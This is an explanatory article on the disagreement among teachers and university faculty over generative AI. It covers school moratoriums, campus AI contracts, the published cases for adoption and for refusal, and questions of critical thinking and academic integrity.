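# The dispute among educators over generative AI: adoption, refusal, critical thinking and academic integrity

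## How generative AI entered teaching, and what educators disagree about

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images when a user asks for them in ordinary language. The best-known systems are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, school teachers and university faculty have disagreed about whether such systems belong in teaching. Some want students to work with them early and often, others would allow them only for particular tasks or ages, and some decline to use them at all. Most of the argument involves the worries that students who rely on a chatbot will not learn to think for themselves and that teachers can no longer tell whose work they are grading.

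### From the first bans to the moratoriums of 2026

American school districts reacted within weeks. Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest district, banned ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). Jenna Lyle, a spokesperson for New York's education department, told Gizmodo that ChatGPT "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills".

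New York's "ban" on ChatGPT allowed exceptions. The district put it on a list of restricted websites that also included YouTube and Netflix, and any school could request access. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, explained this in a May 2023 essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, which announced a change of course. He still thought the early caution was justified, but wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. By August, Los Angeles was also looking into more permissive rules.

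By mid-2025 as many as 84 per cent of American high-school students were already using AI for schoolwork, according to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, from Stanford SCALE, an education research initiative at Stanford University. At the University of California, Los Angeles, 73 per cent of the class of 2025 said in the university's senior survey that they had used generative AI in their studies, according to the Daily Bruin's *Harmful or helpful?* (2026), a student newspaper article about what professors there think of AI.

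Universities began to supply the tools themselves. *Making AI Generative for Higher Education*, an Ithaka S+R study (Baytas and Ruediger, 2025), dates the early rollouts to August 2023 at the University of Michigan, January 2024 at Arizona State University and February 2025 at the California State University system. The University of Chicago, which had run its own chatbot platform since September 2024, later announced access to Claude for all students, faculty and staff, according to the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon. Stanford offers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in a pilot that lasts through August 2027. A university can license these tools for practical reasons, without taking a view about teaching. Stanford University IT's *New AI Tools for Stanford Arrive June 30* explains that research groups were already buying the tools on their own, and that a common licence brought better data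 protection and lower prices.

California State's contract with OpenAI is the largest of these and among the most disputed. In May 2026, while facing budget cuts, the system renewed its subscription to ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities, at $13 million a year for three years. Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026) describes a renewed fight over the system's priorities. LAist reported that the new terms allow up to 675,000 users, up from 500,000. At that maximum, the price is about $19 per user a year. In November 2026 the University of California, a separate system, signed its own agreement with OpenAI for $1.2 million a year, starting in December, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). Faculty critics called that deal "unwise", according to the headline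 of LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). Harvard's administration has also promoted AI in teaching while faculty resistance has grown, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard AI Debate Heats Up* (2026).

Schools turned back towards restriction in autumn 2026. On September 2, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from preschool through 8th grade, nearly 600,000 children or two-thirds of enrolment. The NYC Mayor's Office published the terms in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High-school students get two 45-minute AI literacy lessons a year, covering how generative AI works, where it fails and when its use is appropriate. Up to 50,000 of them may join supervised pilots, some of which cap use at 15 or 20 minutes a week. Later the same day, Los Angeles barred generative AI on district devices for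 all its roughly 378,000 students, also for one year. By then, candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, Walker reported in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (2026).

These moratoriums cover school equipment but not phones or home computers, and even on school equipment generative AI is hard to keep out. Walker notes that Gemini can appear when a student runs a search on a school laptop. New York has had to switch off the generative features of about 38 other classroom products, Klein reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026).

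The systems have changed as much as the rules. In the spring of 2024, when Ithaka S+R and its partner universities interviewed 246 instructors and researchers, a common classroom exercise was to have students catch the chatbot's mistakes. One health sciences professor had students generate research reports and then hunt for invented citations. A political science professor doubted that such lessons would last, because "the tools are going to get better". The leading systems have since improved. They still make things up at times, but in late 2026 they can write a sound undergraduate essay, work through a calculus problem set step by step, or finish a beginner's programming assignment in a minute or two. Teachers therefore can no longer tell from the quality of take-home work alone that a student can do it.

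### What is at stake in an essay outline

Suppose a history teacher asks a class whether the Treaty of Versailles caused the Second World War, and one student asks a chatbot for an outline before writing. The student's request raises the three issues that educators argue about most.

Critical thinking means judging claims, evidence and arguments for oneself and reaching a reasoned conclusion. In this assignment, students do most of it while planning, when they decide whether the treaty mattered more than the Depression, choose evidence to support that decision and anticipate objections. A student who copies the outline's headings and fills them in skips this work, but one who checks the outline against the textbook, finds that it neglects the Depression and rebuilds the argument does much of it, perhaps more than a classmate who writes unaided from memory. Humanities instructors similarly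 told Ithaka S+R interviewers that students need critical reading to assess what a chatbot produces.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. A student who has a chatbot outline an essay has offloaded the ordering of the argument. New York City Public Schools warns that students with a chatbot at hand may more readily "bypass thinking they need to do themselves". The words "need to" matter because people often offload tasks harmlessly, such as to calculators and calendars. An engineering professor told Ithaka S+R that the average quality of student work rose after the professor allowed AI, but students lost some skill at pseudocode, the informal sketch of a program that comes before the code. The professor did not mind the loss in that course, but said that "in other courses, I would not be okay with that". Whether offloading an outline does harm likewise depends on whether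 the teacher set the essay to teach planning or, say, to check knowledge of the 1930s.

Academic integrity is honesty about whose work a student submits, and the trust in grades and degrees that depends on it. If the history teacher forbade chatbots, the student who submits the essay as unaided work has cheated. If the teacher allowed them for planning and the student discloses that use, the student has not been dishonest, even if they learned little. Many students have no clear rule to follow. The public also has a stake in academic integrity. A policy of the University of California's governing board commits the board to "see that the value of the diploma is not diluted".

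A student may let a chatbot do the work with permission and learn nothing, or use one against the rules and think hard about its answers. Better enforcement would therefore not resolve all of the worry about critical thinking, and good evidence that AI helps students learn would not by itself restore confidence in grades.

### From adoption to refusal

Positions on generative AI form a range, and the history essay helps to tell them apart.

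Educators who favour rapid adoption want to bring the tools into teaching now, for example by having the whole class use them to produce outlines and then debate the results. Lori Garrett, a Texas teacher who appears in ABC News' *New York City Public Schools banning AI use through middle school* (2026), uses AI "for nearly everything in the classroom" and has students use it to help them learn. One common reason for adoption is to prepare students for work. An assistant professor of medicine told the Ithaka S+R interviewers that experts who know AI will replace those who do not. Another reason is fairness. Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher and principal who now heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that wealthier children will learn to use AI whatever schools do, so a ban falls hardest on poor children.

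Conditional use allows AI by default but sets terms. A student may ask for an outline if the teacher has agreed and the student discloses the help and perhaps defends the argument aloud. The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that technologies can strengthen teaching "when used judiciously" and that instructors should choose which ones to allow in their classrooms.

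A restrictive policy bars generative AI by default and allows it only for stated tasks, courses or stages of learning. A 7th grader could not ask for the outline in school, but an older student in a supervised pilot might. New York moved from one approach to the other within six months. Its draft guidance of March 2026 rated student uses on a traffic-light scale and put nearly all of them at yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. After protests, the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark", and the September moratorium took away most of that discretion. Some teachers want to go further. Martina Meijer, who teaches fourth grade in the city, told Mills Rodrigo that the rules should also cover high schools, citing the mental-health risks of chatbots for teenagers.

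Educators who refuse generative AI decline on principle to use it in teaching or promote it to students, whatever the task. Several groups set out this position in open letters in 2025. The objection may concern the companies, the labour behind the systems or the purpose of education, so a refuser would want an outline done without a chatbot even if an experiment showed no loss of learning. Evidence about test scores is therefore much more relevant to restriction than to refusal.

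New York's moratorium leaves teachers free to plan lessons with AI. The city's guidance also lets them use it to draft emails to families or analyse student data, but not to determine grades. A teacher can consistently use AI for this work and oppose students using it. Someone who already understands the causes of the war can judge a machine-written quiz on them in a few minutes, whereas students are still supposed to be acquiring the knowledge needed to judge it. But the New York coalition of teachers, parents and students that campaigned for the moratorium objects that the policy puts few limits on staff.

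Whether educators use AI is thus a poor guide to their opinion of it. Whitford (2026), in *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use*, describes a report by the American Association of University Professors in which few faculty members embrace AI enthusiastically, some avoid it for moral or practical reasons, and many users turn to it reluctantly as institutional support shrinks. Counting every user as a supporter would misclassify that last group. Opposition to a campus AI contract is just as ambiguous, since a professor may like ChatGPT and still think the money should go to hiring.

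### What "polarised" can mean

Educators hold positions that are far apart, but calling them polarised could mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

In the strict sense, opinion is polarised when it gathers at two opposed ends with few people between. Suppose 100 teachers rate AI in class from 1 (keep it out) to 5 (use it everywhere). If 50 choose 1 and 50 choose 5, they are polarised. If 20 choose each number, they disagree widely but are not polarised. The average is 3 in both cases, and would also be 3 if all 100 chose 3, so an average cannot show whether teachers are polarised. Researchers need the full spread of answers from a representative sample, on a question that offers a middle position and a separate "don't know" option. To show that educators are *becoming* polarised, they would have to repeat the question over several years.

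Public statements and policy changes cannot show how much the average teacher's views have changed. People with firm views are more likely to write public statements. New York's schools blocked generative AI, then embraced it, then adopted a moratorium, all in under four years, but a new mayor and chancellor made the last change, under pressure from parents as well as teachers. The average teacher's views may have changed much less.

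People also use "polarised" for differences between groups, such as humanities and engineering faculty. Comparing averages is the right evidence for this, provided that the spread within each group is also reported. Suppose engineers average 3.2 on the five-point scale and humanists 2.8, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 in both groups. A large survey would easily detect that gap. Yet if answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen engineer would be more favourable than a randomly chosen humanist only about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. Disciplines can therefore have a real gap between them while most of their members hold much the same range of views.

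Political scientists call hostility between camps affective polarisation. It means dislike or distrust of the people on the other side, and it can run high even where the disagreement over policy is modest. To find it, researchers have to ask about people as well as AI, for instance whether a teacher thinks colleagues who use chatbots are lazy, or colleagues who refuse them are failing their students. Interviews can show how such feelings arise, and online arguments can show how people express them, though the angriest participants probably post the most. Harsh words about a policy or a company are weaker evidence. Brizard called New York's moratorium a "knee-jerk reaction", and a parent campaigner complained to Klein that high-school students would be "guinea pigs for big tech", but neither was attacking teachers who disagreed. The University of California Faculty Association acknowledges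 that its colleagues differ over AI, then writes that "we trust our colleagues — not senior administrators" to decide how to use it. An association that wants members from every camp has good reason to say so, but the distrust it expresses is of management, and a survey that asked only about attitudes to AI would miss it.

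## The published case for rapid adoption

University presidents and deans have made much of the public case for bringing generative AI into teaching quickly. Rey Agudo (2026), in *What Does AI Leadership Even Mean?*, lists op-eds and speeches by the leaders of Dartmouth, where he teaches, and of Harvard, Northeastern, Purdue, Chicago, the University of Tennessee and others. Classroom teachers make a similar case in teaching magazines, blogs and survey comments. The same few arguments recur, and several of them, if followed to their conclusions, support slower or more selective adoption than the people making them want.

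### From "widely used" to "must be taught"

The most common argument starts from how many people already use the tools. In *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a Chronicle of Higher Education forum of fifteen scholars, Avinash Collis cites estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's adults use ChatGPT every week and that around 90 per cent of college students use generative AI in their coursework. He argues that students who abstain put themselves at a disadvantage, so AI is "here to stay" whatever the official policy, and educators should work out how best to use it. Miller (2026), in *What if we teach students how to use AI critically*, argues that students will turn to chatbots whether or not universities ban them, and compares resisting AI with trying to halt the printing press. Sutherland, in *The Age of AI-Enabled Higher Education Has Dawned*,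 writes that the change "cannot be undone".

The premises are that most students already use AI, that bans do not stop them, and that they will keep using it after they graduate. The first is well supported. The second is true of homework but much less so of supervised exams. Even if all three hold, it does not follow that every course should teach with AI. Nearly every student also uses a search engine, and universities typically teach searching in a library session or a methods course. Advocates also have to show that students do not learn to use AI well on their own, that ordinary courses are the right place to teach it, and that doing so will not displace what those courses are meant to teach.

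Anastasia Berg, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, attacked this step in a September 2026 Chronicle essay titled "The Ivy League's Surrender to AI Is Insane". Harvard Magazine reports that her targets were David Deming, the dean of Harvard College, and Sian Leah Beilock, the president of Dartmouth, who had both described AI's effect on learning as inevitable and irreversible. Berg's objection holds even if AI does end up everywhere, because she denies that preparing students for such a world "requires reimagining college as an AI incubator", an idea she calls a sign of "tech illiteracy". Times Higher Education's *Our agency over our words is central to our agency over ourselves* (2026) gives a reason: learning to use a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is easy, while developing a human intellect is hard, so the classroom should be for developing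 the intellect.

The advocates' own figures support Berg's argument. If 90 per cent of students use chatbots, and few of them had lessons first, operating one takes little teaching. Advocates usually reply that using a tool is different from using it well. Agnes Scott College, a women's college in Georgia, added a three-part AI curriculum to its first year in autumn 2026. The EvoLLLution's *What Colleges Get Wrong About AI Education* explains that students who are merely competent become "useful to AI systems", while fluent ones can evaluate and govern them. That is a fair answer, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that a first-year sequence can teach AI literacy. Beyond that, a student who wants to judge a chatbot's account of the Weimar Republic mostly needs to know about the Weimar Republic, which a history course can teach without a chatbot.

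Other critics doubt that adoption is inevitable. Valerie Barr, a computer scientist at Bard College whom theodp quotes in *Why One Computer Science Professor is 'Feeling Cranky About AI' in Education*, wants educators to step back from "the industry assertion that the ship has sailed". *AI Nuisance*, an essay from the American Association of University Professors, recalls the hype over massive open online courses, which The Chronicle covered in a similar forum in 2012. The comparison is imperfect because universities and companies had to promote online courses, whereas students took up ChatGPT unprompted and often against the rules. Past hype is a good reason to distrust forecasts about how universities will change, but it is weak evidence that students will stop using chatbots.

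### What employers will want

Faculty Focus, a magazine about college teaching, argues that graduates "will enter professions already saturated with AI-mediated workflows", so a college that refuses to teach critical use leaves them unprepared. Some universities have promised this teaching to every student. Ohio State has said it will "embed AI education into the core of every undergraduate curriculum", and Purdue's trustees have approved an AI competency requirement for graduation. Belic and Maheshwari (2026), in *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong*, describe and reject a stronger argument, that universities harm students by teaching "counterproductive" skills and are negligent if they keep their conventional standards.

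This argument depends on employers wanting AI skills, universities having a duty to teach them, and the skills staying useful until graduation. The last premise is the weakest. A student who entered college in autumn 2022 started a few weeks before ChatGPT was released and graduated in 2026, when AI systems were far more capable. Prompting tricks taught to that student in early 2023 would have been of little use by then. In The Jakarta Post's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Education* (2026), the economist Pinelopi Goldberg argues that since nobody knows which skills employers will want, universities should return to fundamentals such as careful reading, clear writing and weighing evidence, which "will age far better than narrow technical competencies".

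An Ohio State professor goes further in The Atlantic's *Colleges Are Preparing to Self-Lobotomize*, arguing that putting AI into education erodes the skills students will need in an automated economy. If so, adopting AI to make students more employable would have the opposite effect. AAUP's *AI and Critical Thinking*, by a teacher at Towson University in Maryland, objects that employers gain by passing job training to colleges, often at the expense of students who borrow to attend.

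The advocates' best reply is that students can have both. Goldberg herself thinks students "must learn to work with AI", as informed judges of it. In *AI and the Liberal Arts* (2026), Johnson, the president of Wellesley College, quotes a co-founder of the investment firm BlackRock telling students that the future belongs to liberal arts graduates who can use AI while questioning its limits. But a college that puts little weight on AI training can use the same premise about employers. In Davidson College's *In an AI Economy, a Davidson Education Pays Off* (2026), president Doug Hicks calls a liberal arts education increasingly "AI-proof", citing comments from a co-founder of Anthropic among others, and notes that 95 per cent of the class of 2025 were in work or graduate school within six months. Hicks, like the presidents who promote AI, is also advertising his college, and without a comparison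 with earlier classes, or with colleges that teach AI heavily, that figure cannot show what employers reward.

### Tutors for students and time for teachers

Advocates of AI tutoring reason that individual help works better than a lecture, that no university can afford a human tutor for every student, and that a chatbot can keep explaining the same point in different ways. Students who get stuck late at night usually have nobody else to ask. Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, predicts in the forum by Mounk and colleagues that AI will pair students with "Socratic tutors" that adapt to their abilities and goals. In the same forum, Rebecca Lowe hopes that AI will raise the baseline of human knowledge by reaching people who now miss out on learning.

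In summer 2025, the College Board surveyed more than 3,000 American faculty members for *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-five per cent agreed that AI helps students understand complex concepts through personalised explanations, and 84 per cent agreed that it makes students less likely to engage deeply with course material. At least 39 per cent must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a student can ask a chatbot to explain a proof or have it write the proof just to get the work done.

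The argument therefore depends heavily on how students use the tutor. In The Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn*, the researchers behind one set of "tutor bots" consider it most important that the bot prompts students to think and ask questions rather than thinking for them. A university that buys a general-purpose chatbot for everyone does not get a tutor of this kind. Some general chatbots offer a study mode that holds back answers, but students can turn it off or open another chatbot. Experiments have tested both kinds of tool, and the results differ a good deal.

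The Harvard historian Jill Lepore raises a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect tutor. In *Artificial Education*, Lepore (2026) borrows the term "Waymo effect", named after the driverless taxis, from Daniel Hook, a scientific publishing executive. Hook argues that people who no longer have to deal with another person notice the convenience at once but not what the encounter gave them. Lepore fears the same will happen with office hours, study groups and undergraduate research. Deming, whom Lepore criticises, agrees that students learn many important skills best from the people around them.

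Advocates can reply that a tutor bot supplements live teaching, as it did in the Harvard project, and that the loss Lepore describes is greatest where human attention is plentiful. A Harvard undergraduate who asks Claude instead of a professor gives something up, but a student at a crowded college who works evenings may have had no professor to ask. The survey results fit this argument. At open-enrolment colleges, which admit anyone who applies, 64 per cent of faculty agreed that AI helps through personalised explanations, against 49 per cent at the most selective colleges. Differences in the subjects and tasks they teach might account for some of that gap.

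Advocates also hope AI will save teachers time. A computer science professor at an open-enrolment college told Angehr and colleagues that AI can grade, write quizzes and draft syllabi, "freeing up my time for more meaningful work" such as mentoring, research and course design. The argument depends on the assumptions that much of teaching is routine, that AI does this work well enough to need little checking, and that teachers spend the saved time on students.

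In summer 2025, 38 per cent of professors had used AI to create or revise teaching materials, but few had used it for the most tedious work, with 12 per cent using it for grading and 13 per cent for giving students feedback. A history professor reported that every use tried so far ended in "fact-checking middling summaries". Better models have since weakened that complaint, though someone still has to check a grade that a student may appeal.

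Better models do not strengthen the third premise, because an institution whose staff save time may enlarge classes or hire fewer people, and then nobody gets more mentoring. Lepore points to instructors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who were considering using AI for research help instead of hiring undergraduates. Australian philosophers Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit Universities*, also criticise the enthusiasm for AI as a time-saving "teaching assistant". Advocates disagree about how professors should use the saved time. Hollis Robbins, an English professor at the University of Utah and one of the firmest supporters of rapid change, thinks that AI's greatest benefit is to make professors "scholars and domain experts first, teachers second". This may be good for scholarship, but it would not necessarily give students more of their professors' attention.

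### Handing over the routine parts

In the forum by Mounk and colleagues, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the most careful version of the higher-order-thinking argument by distinguishing a course's essential skills from its incidental ones. Arithmetic is essential in elementary school, which is why teachers there still teach it. It is incidental in college calculus, where allowing calculators freed students from long multiplication and gave them more time for calculus. Narayanan remembers being made to use logarithm tables in India long after calculators were common elsewhere, because teachers wrongly believed the drudgery had educational value. On this view, AI gives colleges an occasion to find similar incidental work in their courses and drop it. The historian Benjamin Breen makes a related case, quoting the anthropologist Margaret Mead's hope in 1963 that automation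 would leave people more time "to think, to paint, to pray".

One objection is that work that is routine for an expert may be formative for a beginner. A professor who can already summarise an article loses nothing by delegating the summary, but a first-year student may learn to find an author's main claim by writing many bad ones. The objection is strongest for essay writing. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, in the same forum, calls writing a technology for examining, arguing and rebutting ideas, so a student who hands over the writing also hands over much of the thinking. If that is right, essays are unlike long multiplication, and a philosophy course that treats them as incidental fails to teach part of its subject.

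What counts as "incidental" can also expand. Calculators did arithmetic and left calculus to the student, but chatbots do both. In a 2026 post on Anthropic's blog, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz suggested that graduate students move towards more experimental fields, since AI can do much theoretical work faster. In *How (Not) to Meet the AI Moment*, the Harvard doctoral student Fernandez del Castillo (2026) objects that this treats graduate students as labour that eats, sleeps and learns slowly. If "incidental" means "whatever a machine can do", each new model removes another part of the curriculum, until students have little higher-order work left and too little training to do it.

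This objection does not defeat Narayanan's version, because his test is the purpose of the course, not whether a machine can do the task. Children still learn arithmetic although a two-dollar calculator is better at it. But someone who knows what the course is for has to apply the test course by course. An instructor could use it to justify permitting AI for formatting a bibliography and forbidding it for the argument, but a university could not use it to justify a single campus-wide push.

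Some advocates respond to the worry about critical thinking by questioning how strong students' skills were before AI. Education Next's *AI Didn't Destroy Critical Thinking. We Did* argues that there was no golden age, since college leaders were already worried about students' critical thinking, communication and problem-solving before ChatGPT. This is a useful caution against idealizing the past, but poor results before AI do not show that AI improves them, and the essay's author had watched AI "supercharge a disengagement spiral" in class.

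### Cheating and the assignments that invite it

Faculty Focus argues that a single high-stakes paper due at 11:59 p.m., with no drafts and no defence, invites students to outsource it. It attributes this to the design of the assignment, "not a moral failing of students". It says that if instructors asked for drafts, version histories, live problem-solving and oral exams, students could use any tool and still have to show what they know. Ian Bogost, writing in the Mounk and colleagues forum, also suspects that AI is a symptom of a broader problem in colleges.

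The second half of the argument concerns enforcement. In Harvard College's *Starting a New Year Together* (September 2026), Deming told students that everyone would benefit from "getting out of the AI-detection business because it damages trust". *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection Software* (2026), a memo from Washington State University's provost's office, reports that between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had offered no evidence beyond a detector's score. Some of those students may have cheated, but the university could not show it. The memo also describes growing anger over false accusations. Policing AI use can cause problems even when a detector works. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle reports that record numbers of students dropped his courses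 after he explained his AI rules, and that he then received his lowest teaching evaluations since 2019.

Deming also makes an argument about fairness. If honest work on a take-home exam earns a B+ and undetected AI work earns an A−, students are penalised for honesty, and the temptation to use AI grows with each classmate who does. He proposes what he calls a "barbell", which encourages AI where it deepens learning and moves the testing of mastery to supervised, pen-and-paper exams. For papers too long to write in an exam room, he suggests "AI acceptance, or even encouragement", perhaps with an oral defence.

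Many who want AI out of the classroom also want the supervised exams, which are hardly controversial. The dispute is over the long paper. In *AI Is No Siren's Call*, a reply to Deming, the Harvard undergraduate Shlomchik (2026) agrees about exams but thinks the dean puts fairness ahead of learning. A twenty-page paper written without AI makes students stay with difficult ideas for weeks. If the college encourages everyone to use AI on it, honest students no longer lose out to cheats, but fewer of them may do the sustained thinking that made the paper worth assigning.

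A business professor in the Angehr and colleagues survey has gone further than Deming, replacing research papers in every class with applied projects and strongly encouraging students to use AI on them. "What I once called cheating I now call intelligent learning," the professor wrote. The new name is fair as far as honesty goes, but whether students learn anything depends on the project. Suppose the task is a marketing plan for a local bakery. A student who interviews the owner, has a chatbot draft the plan and then defends the pricing in front of the class has probably learned some marketing. But the new name hides the fact that a student who hands in the chatbot's first draft has done exactly what the professor used to call cheating.

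A biology professor in the same survey also no longer feels able to assign research papers, and describes this as losing "the main way" students learned to synthesise and extend what they knew. The two professors disagree about whether the paper taught something that its replacement does not.

The claim that assessment was already weak is also only partly right. Before November 2022, students could get a ghostwriter or a sibling to write an unsupervised essay, but this took money or favours, and most wrote their own. Bad design alone does not explain why a form of assessment that had worked tolerably for decades failed within months. Redesign is also difficult. A psychology lecturer told the College Board that staged writing assignments were impossible "in classes with hundreds of students", and had gone back to traditional exams, which suit many students badly. Advocates reply, persuasively,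 that colleges have to change their assessments whoever is to blame. But a college can do so and still keep AI out of its teaching.

### Speed, conditions and commercial ties

Robbins makes the strongest case for rapid adoption in *Universities would prefer not to*, which compares universities to the Victorian Post Office. The Post Office held a monopoly on telegraph lines and dismissed the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. Robbins argues that universities hold a similar monopoly on degrees and use it to slow the public's move into the AI era. The comparison fails in one respect, because the Post Office could keep telephones out of people's homes, and customers waited years for a line, whereas students already have chatbots on their phones. Universities can withhold only credit and instruction, so Robbins, like Berg, has to argue about what a degree should certify. RealClearBooks'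 *The Cognitive Divide* (2025) presents their June 2025 debate on this question, in which Robbins defends AI in general-education courses and Berg argues that its drawbacks clearly outweigh its benefits.

Goldberg, Narayanan and Johnson want adoption on conditions, as does Yascha Mounk, who argues that students need to think both with AI and without it. Greg Niemeyer, a data artist who teaches at Berkeley, sorts learning into "Minus AI, Plus AI, Times AI": work with no technology, work in open collaboration with AI, and work that uses AI as a medium. Deming's position is harder to classify. He says that Harvard must "move faster", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Deming Says Harvard Must “Move Faster” on AI* (2026), but he expects only advisory guidelines, ranging from help with enforcing a ban to help with using AI. Berg's phrase "AI incubator" overstates that plan, though it comes closer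 to Deming's advice on papers. Instructors can care less about the pace of adoption than about who decides. One told McLean (2026), in *How to navigate AI adoption*, that AI "can't just be implemented one way from the top".

Several of the speakers work for institutions that buy from AI companies, or have published or presented on a company's platform. Niemeyer presented his scheme on an OpenAI forum, and Schwartz's post appeared on Anthropic's blog. Harvard offers Claude to its members, and Lepore reports that any student or professor there may request up to $2,500 of usage a month. Aoun's university, Northeastern, has had an agreement with Anthropic since April 2025. In The Boston Globe's *Dartmouth College Went All-In on AI. Then Came the Tension* (2026), Sydney Saubestre, an analyst at the think tank New America, says the companies are in an "arms race" to get onto campuses.

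The university pays the company under these contracts, so they differ from paid endorsements, and a president who already believed in AI would be likely to sign one. But signing gives a president reason to defend the purchase. Beilock is the clearest case. When Dartmouth (2025) announced its partnership with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, she said that the college would show the world how to use AI "wisely in pursuit of knowledge". She could also receive money from Anthropic. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), quoting Dartmouth's student newspaper, reports that more than 130 of the college's arts and sciences faculty, including Beilock, have publications named in a copyright suit against Anthropic, which the company agreed to settle for $3,000 per work.

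## The published case for refusal and restriction

The contracts that university presidents defend are among the first things refusers reject. They set out their case most fully in two open letters in the summer of 2025, one from the Netherlands and one by an American and an Australian. The letters share most of their arguments, but their requests differ.

### What the two letters ask for

Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, computational cognitive scientists at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and 29 colleagues sent *Open Letter* (2025) to the boards of Dutch universities on June 27. Many of the senders are specialists in AI, computing or the ethics of technology. They want the boards to keep AI out of the universities' own software, ban it for student assignments "in the same way we ban essay mills", and stop normalising the industry's hype. They also want protection for staff who enforce these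 principles, and scholarly discussion of AI free of industry money. *Open brief* (2025), the Dutch-language page for the letter, had 1,650 signatures by January 2026.

Nine days after the Dutch letter, Melanie Dusseau, who teaches English at the University of Findlay in Ohio, and Miriam Reynoldson, who teaches at RMIT University in Melbourne, published *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025). The letter consists mainly of eight personal pledges, none of which forbids students to use chatbots. Signatories promise not to use generative AI to mark student work, give feedback or design any part of a course. They will not promote institutional products built on "unethically-developed" models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, repeat sales claims without evidence, or train students to replace their own effort with AI. They will not rewrite a curriculum to add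 AI literacy or force colleagues to use technology they find unethical. They promise to respect students who also refuse AI, and they ask institutions to honour their right to keep these pledges.

A copy of the July letter hosted by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and dated November 29, 2025, has 1,189 signatures. A year later the letter had 1,467, so about four-fifths of the signers joined in the first five months. A signature counts as "verified" once the signer clicks a link in an email, which confirms an email address but not a job. The signers of the two letters include librarians, students, software developers and a school governor. Because the signers are self-selected, the totals don't measure how common refusal is among educators.

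Not everyone who avoids generative AI refuses it. *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*, a guide by the American writing scholars Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes, defines refusal as a conscious and intentional choice not to use generative AI, "when and where we are able to do so". In *Digital self-Efficacy as a foundation for a generative AI usage framework* (2026), a study of about 265 French faculty, 95 respondents used generative AI in their work and 109 did not, mostly for practical reasons such as lack of time or training. The other 61 or so, 23 per cent, had decided against it. Some of them saw no benefit or distrusted the output, so the share who refused on principle was smaller.

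The Dutch group then wrote an academic paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), complaining that universities do not treat rejecting AI as "a valid position". The paper, since published in the journal Digital Culture & Education, is a position piece with 18 authors and no new experiment. It proposes five principles for academic work: honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. Under these principles, researchers should, for instance, disclose their use of AI and use only open-source products validated for the purpose. ChatGPT fails this test, but an open system validated for one scientific task might pass. The principles are thus less absolute than the paper's rhetoric, which compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry.

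### Effort as the learning

A student's first draft on the Treaty of Versailles might blame reparations for the rise of Hitler. While checking dates, the student finds that the German economy had been recovering for several years before 1929, so the second draft has to include the Depression and explain how the two causes fit together. The assignment is worth setting because of this work between drafts, which a chatbot removes if it supplies the second draft at once.

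Guest, van Rooij and their colleagues make the point more generally in the Dutch letter. They write that academic training is meant to develop the skills to solve problems that nobody has solved before, and that solving known problems quickly is no substitute. Jed Williams, a high-school teacher in Belmont, Massachusetts, who signed the July letter, says in *'It Will Stunt My Growth as a Teacher'* (Langreo, 2025) that AI tools exist to relieve people of "cognitive challenge", which beginners in programming need most. Dylan Kane, a middle-school maths teacher in Colorado, told Langreo that to learn something, students must be "thinking about it and not finding shortcuts to avoid thinking".

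The argument holds only if the assignment exists to change the student rather than to produce a text, the effort brings about that change, and the chatbot removes that effort. Hardly anyone disputes the first condition. The second holds for some kinds of effort but not others. For example, a beginner who spends an hour hunting for a missing bracket learns mostly how to look for brackets. The third depends on how the student uses the tool. *Against the "Against"* (2025), a reply to Guest and colleagues on the psychology blog Replication Index, gives examples in which students do more thinking with AI. They question a statistical model until they understand its assumptions, argue with a chatbot about competing theories, or have it rephrase a specialist article before they read the original.

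Experiments are needed to determine whether such uses are typical and whether they help. The Dutch group writes that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning", while Dusseau and Reynoldson write in the July letter that there is "insufficient evidence" of genuine learning gains. The Dutch claim needs proof of harm, but the July claim only puts the burden of proof on those who want to change how people teach, which is reasonable when students are the test subjects. The Dutch letter's sources include a 2025 study by Michael Gerlich that found a correlation between frequent AI use and weaker critical thinking. That correlation may arise partly because weaker thinkers turn to AI more.

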